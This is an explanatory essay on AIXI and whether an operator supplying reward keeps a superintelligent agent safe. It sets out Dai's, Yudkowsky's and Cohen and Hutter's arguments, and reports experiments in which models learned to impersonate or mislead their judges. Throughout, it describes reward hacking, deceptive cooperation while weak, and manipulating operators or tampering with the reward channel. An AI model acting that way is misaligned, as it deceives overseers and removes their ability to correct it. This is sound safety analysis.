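# AIXI and the human operator who supplies its reward: does this make the design safe at superintelligent scale?

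## AIXI and where its reward comes from

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of the world it is in. It receives observations along with a number called the reward, and at every moment it uses unlimited computing power to pick the action with the highest expected total reward from then on. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. This also makes AIXI a natural test case for arguments about machines far more intelligent than people.

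AIXI's definition doesn't specify what the reward is for. The same agent would play chess if winning games brought reward, and would fold laundry if folding shirts did. So when asked what AIXI's goals are, people often answer that a human will direct the agent by supplying its reward. Whether that would be safe depends on how the reward enters the definition.

### The loop of actions and percepts

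AIXI and its environment take turns. The environment is everything outside the agent, including people. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a real-valued reward $r_k$. Nonzero rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess game that yields +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

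The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. AIXI aims to maximise its total reward over its lifetime of $m$ cycles. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play chess badly, because moves before the last one earn no reward.

So far the set-up is nearly symmetrical, with two machines that each read what the other writes. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) breaks the symmetry by designating part of the agent's input as reward. His reason is that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Letting humans direct the agent through reward was thus part of the theory's original motivation, though the mathematics does not require the reward to come from humans.

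### Weighting programs by length

The agent could calculate which action to take if it knew the laws of its environment. It does not, so it needs a way to divide its belief among all the laws that might hold. Ray Solomonoff, an early artificial intelligence researcher, published a way to do this in 1964. His method treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints data. It fixes one universal computer $U$, which can run any program, and gives every program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits the prior weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$.

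A program's weight is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A particular ten-bit program has weight 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight. The coding must ensure that no program is the beginning of another, so that the weights don't add up to more than one. Short programs represent simple explanations, so the rule is a numerical form of Occam's razor, though a long program that fits the data also keeps some weight. As data arrive, learning eliminates every program that would have printed something else, and the rest keep their relative weights.

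If the data come from some computable process $\mu$, Solomonoff's predictions provably converge to the true probabilities. The expected total of their squared errors over an infinite future stays below about $0.35 \times K(\mu)$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 350 plus the constant.

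In Hutter's extension to an acting agent, the programs now take the agent's actions as input and print percepts, each of which includes a reward. A single hypothesis therefore covers both how the world responds and what brings reward. AIXI never receives a rule that connects the two, so it has to infer one from the history, as it infers everything else.

### The equation

In Hutter's one-line version, AIXI's action in cycle $k$ is

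$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The percepts up to cycle $k-1$ have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong contributes nothing. Each remaining program adds its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and the sum measures how plausible one particular future is.

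The square bracket holds the total reward in that future, from the present cycle to the last. Each $\sum$ before it averages over possible percepts, and each $\max$ selects the agent's best action at a later cycle. They alternate because a later choice may depend on what the agent has seen by then. The $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest average reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy for a mixture of all environments in proportion to their prior weights.

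The number $m$ fixes the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts reward. Hutter regards $m$ as the only significant arbitrary element in the theory. A designer can set it directly or use discounting, which multiplies a reward $n$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma$ below 1. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) includes discounting in its statement of the equation. Discounting also introduces a time scale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ looks about a hundred cycles ahead. The horizon can also grow with the agent's age. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing because people aged $k$ years seldom plan more than $k$ years ahead.

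Without a horizon, an agent can put off its reward for ever. Hutter imagines an agent that earns $l$ days of holiday by working $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row, and only the holidays carry reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for ten days and rest for a hundred. With an infinite lifetime, one more day of work always earns a longer holiday, so the agent never stops working and collects nothing. Somebody has to choose how to weigh near reward against distant reward because, as Genewein and colleagues also say, the trade-off has no unique optimal solution.

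### One decision worked by hand

Suppose AIXI faces two levers and only two programs have not been ruled out. (The real sum has infinitely many.) In both programs, the left lever gives a reward of 0.6 at every pull. The right lever gives 0 in program A, which is ten bits long, and 1 in program B, which is twelve bits long. The programs' weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, a ratio of four to one, so they become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to one.

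With one cycle left, the left lever has an expected reward of 0.6 and the right lever has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so AIXI pulls left.

With ten cycles remaining, pulling the left lever every time earns 6.0. Pulling the right lever first shows which program is correct while the agent can still use that information. If the right lever pays 0, program B has output a wrong percept and drops out, and the agent pulls the left lever for the other nine cycles, earning 5.4. If it pays 1, program A drops out, and the agent stays with the right lever for a total of 10. The expected total is 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.32, so AIXI pulls right first, even though it assigns an 80 per cent probability to that pull paying nothing.

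| Cycles left | Left every time | Right first, then the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.32 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 67.52 |

The agent switches to exploring when its horizon reaches six cycles. It needs no built-in preference for exploration, because exploring increases expected total reward when enough time remains to use what it reveals. A longer horizon can therefore change the agent's choice even if its beliefs stay the same.

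An agent that guesses wrong about the levers loses one cycle, but Hutter also describes a pair of environments in which an agent can never recover from a wrong guess. In the first environment, starting with action A leads to a reward of 1 forever, and starting with action B leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. No agent can do well in both, so AIXI can be optimal only on average, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under the same prior weights.

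The weights, which form AIXI's prior, depend on the choice of universal computer $U$, because $U$ determines how long each program is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results, some by Hutter and his colleague Jan Leike, showing that a badly chosen prior can stop AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. The agent may then follow a mediocre policy indefinitely, as long as that policy earns tolerable reward.

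### Why study an agent that nobody can build

No computer can run AIXI because its equation sums over all programs, and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever finish printing the required percepts. A program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action, but nothing indicates when they have settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The AIXI Architecture*, therefore presents Hutter's agent as a formal model of what the field of AI should be building, not as a blueprint.

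Hutter's bounded version, AIXI*tl*, is computable. It searches among policies that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each policy outputs a proposed action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. AIXI*tl* admits only those policies for which it can find a proof, of limited length, that the estimates never exceed the expected reward under AIXI's own prior. In each cycle it runs all the admitted policies and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, it does at least as well as every policy within the limits that has a short enough proof, but it excludes good policies that lack one. It is also impractical, because computation per cycle grows as $2^l \times t$, and for 1,000-bit policies the first factor is about $10^{301}$. Looser approximations can be run, and one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man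 and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

One argument for studying the ideal agent anyway applies to any limiting case. Genewein and colleagues point out that one can approach superintelligence from below, by extrapolating from present systems, at the risk that the real thing turns out very different, or bound it from above with a theory of the optimum. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but hard to do without when trying to understand more complicated cases. Hutter argues that because the agent is completely formal, one can try to prove whether a superintelligent reward maximiser would be friendly or would threaten its teacher.

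The idealisation is useful for safety arguments because if control through reward fails with an agent that makes no avoidable errors of inference or planning, better inference and planning will not fix the problem. Success with AIXI would be weaker evidence, since a scheme that works on AIXI could still fail on a real machine with limited abilities. AIXI also has peculiarities of its own, such as lying outside the class of environments it considers, so that it has no model of itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that a significant gap remains between the theory and today's AI practice. A result about AIXI therefore shows where reward maximisation leads when the agent is not held back by lack of ability, but applying that result to any actual system requires separate evidence.

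### Three ways to supply the reward

The reward occurs in the equation twice, as a quantity to add up and as part of what the programs have to print. The equation doesn't specify what a reward stands for. In the lever example, the arithmetic would have been the same whether the levers released medicine or poison. Standard AIXI values histories only by adding up the rewards it receives. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) constructs a variant without rewards, in which the environment produces only observations and the agent values histories by its own utility function.

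Hutter writes that AI systems should be useful to humans, but that outside special cases nobody knows the utility function or the environment in advance. AIXI handles the unknown environment with Solomonoff's prior. It handles the unknown utility function by taking rewards from outside, so the knowledge of what is useful must lie in whatever issues them.

A designer can write a formula that computes the reward from a record of events, as in the chess example. This suits tasks with a clear measure of success. For other tasks, a formula easily misses what its author meant. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a trained agent crashed round in circles instead of finishing the course because it had found that this gave a high score. One response is to add requirements to the formula. *Pitfalls of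 learning a reward function online* describes a shift from this approach to systems that learn a model of the reward, often with a person in the loop.

A commenter on *Save the princess*, an online essay about AIXI, objects to the stock example of a man named Bob who pushes a reward button. The commenter argues that the chess computer Deep Blue could not blackmail its programmers however much computing power it had. That seems right, but mostly because Deep Blue can only move chess pieces, whereas AIXI's definition doesn't limit what its actions may affect.

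The reward can also come from a sensor tied to the machine's survival. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body. Animals have similar internal signals that track the state of their organs. The sensor gives the robot a reason to maintain itself, but the robot may not learn how in time. Hutter notes that it may work perfectly until the battery is almost flat and then stop for good, before it has had time to learn about recharging. It would need some inborn skills or a protected childhood. Even if this works, the sensor only rewards the robot for looking after itself. Making it useful to others requires another source of reward, so Hutter's robot also receives part of its reward from teachers.

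The operator is the person or group who enters the reward. The reward channel is everything physical between the operator's judgement and the number the agent receives, such as a button, a wire or a memory cell. In the simplest case, the operator has two signals, 1 for good and 0 for bad.

Hutter gives reasons to think that even so thin a signal can teach complicated things. He argues that a rather crude teacher will do, as long as the rewards lean in the right direction. The rewards also don't have to carry the content of the lesson. If the operator shows the agent worked examples, AIXI can learn the relation between question and answer from the observations alone, and it needs rewards only to discover that giving answers of that kind brings reward. Hutter offers this as a plausible sketch, not a theorem.

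### The safety claim and two objections to it

The claim that an operator makes AIXI safe can be set out as follows.

1. The operator knows what he or she wants the agent to bring about.
2. The operator enters a high reward when the agent brings it about.
3. The operator can withhold reward when the agent does anything else.
4. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.
5. Therefore AIXI does what the operator wants.

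Premise 4 is true by definition. The argument is attractive because nobody has to write down human values beforehand; the operator can recognise good results as they come and correct bad ones. The premises also place no limit on the agent's intelligence, so if the argument is sound, it covers a superintelligent agent as well as a toy one. Extra intelligence would then be welcome, because a better maximiser will find better ways to earn its reward.

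One objection is that AIXI's designer has left the operator to solve the problem of goal specification, which is to state what an agent should bring about in a way that leads it to do what its makers want. The operator must do this by judging how much reward to give for whatever a far more capable agent produces. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised an objection of this kind in 2002. The objection bears on premises 1 and 2.

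The other objection is that a capable agent has reason to take over the reward. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, and the operator, the button and the wire are all part of the environment it acts on. Hutter himself wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and that where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI may hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought it would probably resist the hacking if its reward served its survival, much as most people stay away from hard drugs, and he considered manipulation a problem with any intelligence superior to ours, not one specific to AIXI. Yudkowsky counts the seizure of the reward signal among the main things AIXI illustrates. This objection bears on premise 3, because an operator who has lost control of the reward channel can no longer withhold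 reward.

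## What the operator has to judge, and why that is the hard part

Suppose the reward channel works perfectly, so nobody interferes with the button or the wire and the agent doesn't manipulate the operator. The operator still has to decide how much reward each result deserves, and AIXI will learn from those decisions, including the mistaken ones. Safety then depends on whether the operator can tell good results from bad ones.

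### Wei Dai's message to Hutter

In April 2002 Hutter described his theory on a mailing list and invited discussion. Dai (2002) replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers*. He pointed out that whatever people really want from AIXI is contained in the part of the environment that computes the reward, and asked how that part could be smart enough to evaluate the agent's decisions. He argued that unless the evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit weaknesses in the evaluation and collect reward without achieving any real objective. He gave drug abusers as a familiar example.

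Dai objected that if we assume a good enough evaluator, "we've just moved the problem around". AIXI's equation specifies which action to take once rewards are given. If safety also requires an evaluator that recognises good outcomes as reliably as the agent can produce them, somebody still has to find that evaluator, and the equation doesn't specify how. When the evaluator is a human operator, the problem gets harder as the agent becomes more capable, because the operator's intelligence stays the same. Dai suggested moving the evaluation into the agent instead, but thought this would be very difficult.

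His requirement looks too strong as a general rule, because checking is often easier than doing. A beginner can see that a chess game has ended in checkmate, and a simple program can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. For tasks like these, an evaluator can safely reward an agent far more capable than itself.

But people would want a superintelligent agent for other work too, such as designing a drug or an economic policy. The operator sees the proposal and its early results, and has to enter a reward before knowing what happens twenty years later. Waiting longer helps only with harms that the operator will eventually notice. So a weaker version of Dai's requirement still holds. The operator must be able to recognise every kind of bad work that the agent might find worthwhile to produce, even if the operator is less intelligent than the agent.

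### The case for a crude teacher

Hutter's view that a crude teacher is good enough, provided the rewards lean in the right direction, is supported by simple arithmetic. Suppose the operator means to give 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, but presses the wrong button 40 per cent of the time, at random. A good answer then receives 0.6 on average and a bad one 0.4. With enough experience, AIXI can work out which kind brings more reward, and from then on it gives good answers every time. The random errors only slow its learning, and it ends up more reliable than the operator.

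Errors that follow a pattern are different. Suppose one rare kind of bad answer has its mistake where the operator never checks, and earns the reward 90 per cent of the time. The operator's overall error rate hardly changes, because such answers are rare at first. Once AIXI has learned what they earn, it will give nothing else. "The right direction" therefore means that good answers must earn more on average than every bad answer the agent could give, including those the operator has never seen.

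Hutter doesn't claim that this condition will be met automatically. He expects many features of AIXI's behavior to depend on its upbringing, and writes that some questions about that behavior need rigorous investigation before anyone releases his imagined robot into society.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then building a system called Novamente, made a fuller case for teaching. Goertzel (2002) separates values that a program can measure from values that it can't. A programmer can build in the creation of new patterns, which is measurable, but not life or happiness, because a young AI has no concept of either for the code to refer to. Novamente tried to increase the satisfaction of a component called the PleasureNode, and Goertzel proposed giving teachers a direct way to raise it. If the system repeatedly felt pleasure in the presence of happy people, it would learn that happy people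 are valuable.

This is very close to an operator with a reward button, and it is attractive for the same reason. People can recognise happiness without being able to define it, so teaching by example avoids the need for a definition that nobody knows how to write.

Goertzel wrote that it was "anybody's guess" whether the taught values would survive once the system had rewritten itself beyond human understanding. In a 2003 debate with Yudkowsky, he agreed that AI morality is a deep and non-obvious challenge, but he was unsure whether safe progress required a systematic theory of it, or whether anyone yet knew enough to formulate one. He expected to learn more by experimenting with working systems. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still held that nobody could guarantee friendly behaviour. They offered ethical instruction, suited to the system's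 stage of development, as one of several ways to improve the odds. They also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved.

For most engineering this would be a sensible attitude. Early failures are usually small, and they show the engineer what to fix.

### Good behaviour from a weak agent

Yudkowsky replied to Goertzel in 2003 that experience might not reveal the mistake in time. He imagined a programmer who falsely believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. The programmer builds an entirely selfish AI and tells it that cooperation serves its interests. This is true while the AI is young, because it depends on the programmer for most of its information and the programmer can punish it whenever it misbehaves. So it cooperates, and every lesson seems to confirm the programmer's theory.

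Later the AI becomes much more intelligent than its teacher and works out that cooperating with humans no longer benefits it. By then it also understands deception well enough to hide the discovery. The programmer has had no warning, because the false beliefs and the true ones predicted the same behaviour while the AI was weak.

AIXI has unlimited computing power from the start, so in its case the story has to be about growth in its knowledge, and perhaps in its ability to affect the world. Early on, pleasing the operator may well be the best way to earn reward. An agent that shared the operator's aims would act in much the same way at this stage, so the operator can't tell from good conduct alone which kind of agent he or she is teaching. AIXI's operator doesn't have to guess, because AIXI is defined as maximising reward. Goertzel could at least hope that his system would come to hold the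 values it had been taught. Teaching can change what AIXI expects to be rewarded for, but AIXI will still maximise reward.

Goertzel accepted that the bad outcome could happen, but said he had read nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that supported even a rough estimate of its probability. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could formally prove such an outcome, since it depends on the mistakes people tend to make, and that much of his own confidence came from theory he had not published. The argument therefore supports the limited but important conclusion that good behaviour under close supervision is weak evidence about behaviour afterwards, but it gives no reason to think that teaching always fails.

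### Hibbard's happy faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a more definite plan for teaching by reward. Yudkowsky (2006) quotes it at length in *Re: Two draft papers*. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. These machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. Hibbard described the resulting attitude as unconditional love for all humans.

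Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine built like this might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. A young AI can't make these pictures, so its trainers never get the chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the vast number of microscopic smiles far outweighs the trainers' frowns.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called these assumptions contradictory because they made the AI intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn that difference.

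Yudkowsky answered in a second message that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. He used the story of an army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days instead. The network could tell the photographs apart. But if the army had wanted a weather detector, it could have supplied the same photographs with the same labels, and a network that detected tanks would have failed.

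He then gave an example in which the training set has three human smiles labeled "plus" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars labeled "minus". The AI becomes more capable and encounters new things, including galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. One rule counts only human smiles as plus, and another counts anything shaped like a smile. Both rules fit the whole training set, but they give different labels to the smiley faces. More computing power won't show which rule the trainers had in mind, because the new data don't contain that information.

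Hibbard had a good reply to this. People constantly rely on agreement about how to classify things to understand one another, and a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do if their agreement reinforces its learning. He had already revised his plan along these lines in 2004. One process keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by human agreement. Another process learns how to behave, reinforced by the happiness that the first process recognises.

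Hibbard also repudiated the hard-wired version and asked for a fairer test case. In his version, the machine would recognise human emotions as accurately as any person. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it could never gain by killing unhappy people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky thought these refinements didn't address the problem, and that the 2004 design had the same fault as the old one. Instead of smiley faces, the machine could make molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

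Hibbard was right that a superintelligent machine would know what people mean by happiness. AIXI would learn this too if it improved its predictions. But a hard-wired recogniser that scores a smiley face as a happy person keeps rewarding smiley faces, however well the agent understands the mistake. The 2004 plan is better because it involves people again. A live operator who saw a galaxy full of smiley faces would presumably refuse to reward it.

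In this respect an operator with a button is safer than Hibbard's original design, but only where people can judge the outcome correctly. The smiley face is an easy case because, as Hibbard pointed out, almost everybody agrees about it. The hard cases are outcomes that nearly everybody would approve of because people can't see what is wrong with them.

### Picking the option that looks best

An operator can be unbiased and still overrate the options a capable agent picks. Suppose each option open to the agent has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator's judgement adds an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The agent picks the option the operator rates highest.

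The variances of true value and error add up to 2, so judged values have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten standard normal draws is 1.54 on average, so the best-looking of ten options has an expected judged value of √2 × 1.54 = 2.18. True value and error contribute equally to the spread, so an option's true value is on average half its judged value, or 1.09 for the chosen option.

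With 1,000 options, the judged value rises to 4.58 and the true value to 2.29. The operator's overestimate has more than doubled, although the operator judges each option as well as before. The outcome has still improved, and this operator gets about 71 per cent of the true value a perfect judge would have got, whatever the number of options. If all errors were like this, Hutter's crude teacher would do quite well.

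Real errors may have heavier tails than the normal distribution, which would make very large errors much more common. Suppose that one option in a thousand also has a hidden flaw that makes the operator overrate it by 10 points, and that the flaw is unrelated to the option's true value. With ten options, there is a 1 per cent chance that at least one is flawed. With 1,000 options the chance is 63 per cent, and when there is a flawed option, the operator almost always rates one highest.

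| Number of options | True value with a perfect judge | Judged value with normal errors | True value with normal errors | True value with normal errors and rare flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

In the last column, the operator does worse with 1,000 options than with ten, because a more thorough search turns up the options that the operator badly misjudges. The effect is stronger if the probability of a large error falls only slowly as the size of the error increases, as under a power law. A very high judged value then nearly always comes from a very large error, so the true value of the chosen option falls back towards the average as the number of options grows.

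These figures come from a toy model in which the options are random draws. AIXI compares plans over its whole lifetime, and even with only ten possible actions per cycle, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred actions. It also learns from its history what the operator tends to overrate, so it doesn't have to rely on luck to find such options. Safety therefore depends less on the operator's average accuracy on ordinary cases than on how large the rare errors are and whether the agent can find them.

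### Measurements of weaker judges

Researchers can now use language models to measure how reliable a judge remains when another system trains on its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes was the reward. The judge didn't change during training and didn't have the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure what was happening.

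Working alone, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73 per cent and then declined, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and the rate of this behaviour had reached about 90 per cent by 30 per cent of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner.

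Dai had predicted this pattern. In the experiment, training should have stopped at the peak, but only someone with the correct answers could have known when that was.

Dai's wording might suggest that an evaluator at least as capable as the agent would solve the problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and some were about sixteen times larger. Like the judge in the Gemini experiment, these judges did not see the correct answers.

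With a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller model's true accuracy fell from 33 to 9 per cent, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68 to 100 per cent. With a related judge of 7 billion parameters, accuracy stayed at 33 per cent. But this judge, about fifteen times the size of the smaller model, accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers late in training, up from 16 per cent at the start. It also accepted a solution from the larger model that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

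Being more capable than the agent is not enough if the judge still has weaknesses the agent can learn to exploit. Across Wang's twelve pairings, the model tended to fool a judge less if the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start (a rank correlation of −0.69). Two planned comparisons gave evidence against the idea that the capability gap determines how soon the judge is fooled, though Wang cautions that twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. The study also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did.

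Wang also trained both models with the correct answers as the reward. The larger one improved by about 5 percentage points, which suggests that the judge's errors had held it back. The smaller one still showed no clear gain, so the judge's errors can't explain its lack of progress.

An operator might get help with the judging. Kenton and colleagues tested debate, in which the model also plays a critic that earns reward when the judge rejects the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 per cent without the critic to 74.7 with it, compared with 77.3 when the reward was based on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy no longer collapsed after the peak. This is the best evidence here that, with help, a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system for longer.

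The researchers had to limit the critic to at most 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every time by being long-winded. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps when the critic can classify answers more accurately than the judge can alone, and their results are consistent with this. An operator in this position depends on an assistant with better judgement than his or her own, and on rules that make honesty the assistant's best strategy. Part of Dai's problem has therefore shifted again, to designing those rules.

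A human operator, unlike a judge that stays fixed throughout training, can learn from mistakes, but only after noticing them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports how well human evaluators judged a model's work before and after the model was trained on a reward meant to reflect human approval. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. They approved more of the model's programs after the training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct.

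In all these experiments, somebody could look up the right answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ for value judgements and for work that humans find hard to evaluate, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. An operator could refuse to reward work that nobody can check, but then the agent would have no reason to do that work, which includes much of what people would want a superintelligent agent for.

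## Why AIXI learns to predict the signal and not the task

Suppose the operator never misjudges AIXI's work, so that good work always earns a high reward and bad work a low one. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) points out that this scheme works in practice for weak agents but doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to do good work. Even if only good work has ever brought AIXI reward, the operator can't make sure that nothing else would.

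*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines what a capable agent would conclude from such rewards. Its argument starts with a thought experiment in which the problem of judging the world is already solved.

### A magic box and a camera

Cohen and Hutter describe the set-up for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is, and it is never wrong. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward and picks actions to maximise it.

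After a while, the agent has a record in which its reward always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Because these two numbers have never differed, the record doesn't show which one the reward will match in future.

The task hypothesis is that reward depends on the box, and therefore on the state of the world, while the signal hypothesis is that it depends on what reaches the camera. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the box is further than the camera from the agent's computation. Other hypotheses lie further along the reward channel, such as that reward depends on the number passing down a wire. If a human operator replaces the box, reward depends on good work under the task hypothesis and on the key the operator presses under the signal hypothesis.

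The box's number cannot be improved, but it has to reach the agent through a physical device, and the agent can act on physical devices. A more careful scoring formula therefore would not solve this problem, though it would have kept the boat in the boat race on the course.

### The six assumptions

Cohen explains the paper's assumptions one by one in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. (RL is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward.) In the paper's order, they are roughly these:

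1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands what new information is worth.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis and in favour of the task hypothesis.
4. Some experiment that would tell the two hypotheses apart costs little.
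5. If the agent has a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action probably lets it take control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 and 3 lead the agent to take both hypotheses seriously, and Assumptions 2 and 4 lead it to test them. The wiring determines the result, because the agent receives whatever number the camera records. Assumptions 5 and 6 matter only for the last step, in which the agent secures its reward against people who object.

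Cohen supports assumption 1 with the example of an agent that has to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must spend the first few rounds of every game guessing what brings reward and testing its guesses. He is more cautious about assumption 2 because he has designed an agent that violates it. He thinks ordinary progress in the field will produce agents that satisfy assumption 2 unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent this.

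Assumption 1 holds for AIXI by definition if a computer could in principle simulate the world, because AIXI considers every computable hypothesis. Assumption 2 holds too, which is why AIXI pulled the uncertain lever once it had enough cycles left to use what it would learn. Assumptions 5 and 6 are partly about the world and the people in it. So the dispute over what AIXI will come to believe is about assumptions 3 and 4, which concern its prior and what it would give up to run an experiment.

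### A number to maximise, or evidence about a goal

If the agent puts a piece of paper with a 1 written on it between the box and the camera while the box displays 0.3, the agent receives a reward of 1.

AIXI has just received a 1 while the box displayed something else. The signal hypothesis predicted this correctly and the task hypothesis did not, which settles the matter for AIXI. This is not a misunderstanding, since the signal hypothesis was true all along. Cohen and colleagues make this point in their 2021 paper. One hypothesis open to AIXI is "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer", and they expect it to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true.

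A different kind of agent treats the number as evidence about a goal that it can't observe directly. It can interpret the 1 in two ways. The paper may have produced a false message, from which the agent can learn nothing about the goal, or the goal may always have been for the camera to see high numbers, in which case the paper achieved it. The agent can't check these interpretations against the goal itself, because it knows the goal only through such messages. If the operator explains that the paper doesn't count, the explanation is another message, and the agent can again treat the sending of that message as the goal.

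Cohen and colleagues conclude in the 2022 paper that an agent of this kind can never separate the message from what the message is about. It may decide that sending the reward itself satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that".

These two cases call for different responses, though people often treat them as one. AIXI faces a question of fact, and once key presses no longer match the work done, evidence pushes it towards the signal hypothesis. Observation can't settle the other agent's question, so its behaviour depends on how it was inclined to read messages at the start. A designer can try to shape that inclination, but experience won't correct an agent that starts with the wrong reading.

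### Two hypotheses and one slip of the finger

Bayes' rule shows how fast AIXI's beliefs can move. For a hypothesis $\nu$ and a history $h$, the updated weight is

$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)}$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight and $P_\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gave to the percepts in $h$, given the agent's actions. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we compare the task hypothesis $T$ with the signal hypothesis $S$:

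$$\frac{w(T\mid h)}{w(S\mid h)}=\frac{w(T)}{w(S)}\times\frac{P_T(h)}{P_S(h)}$$

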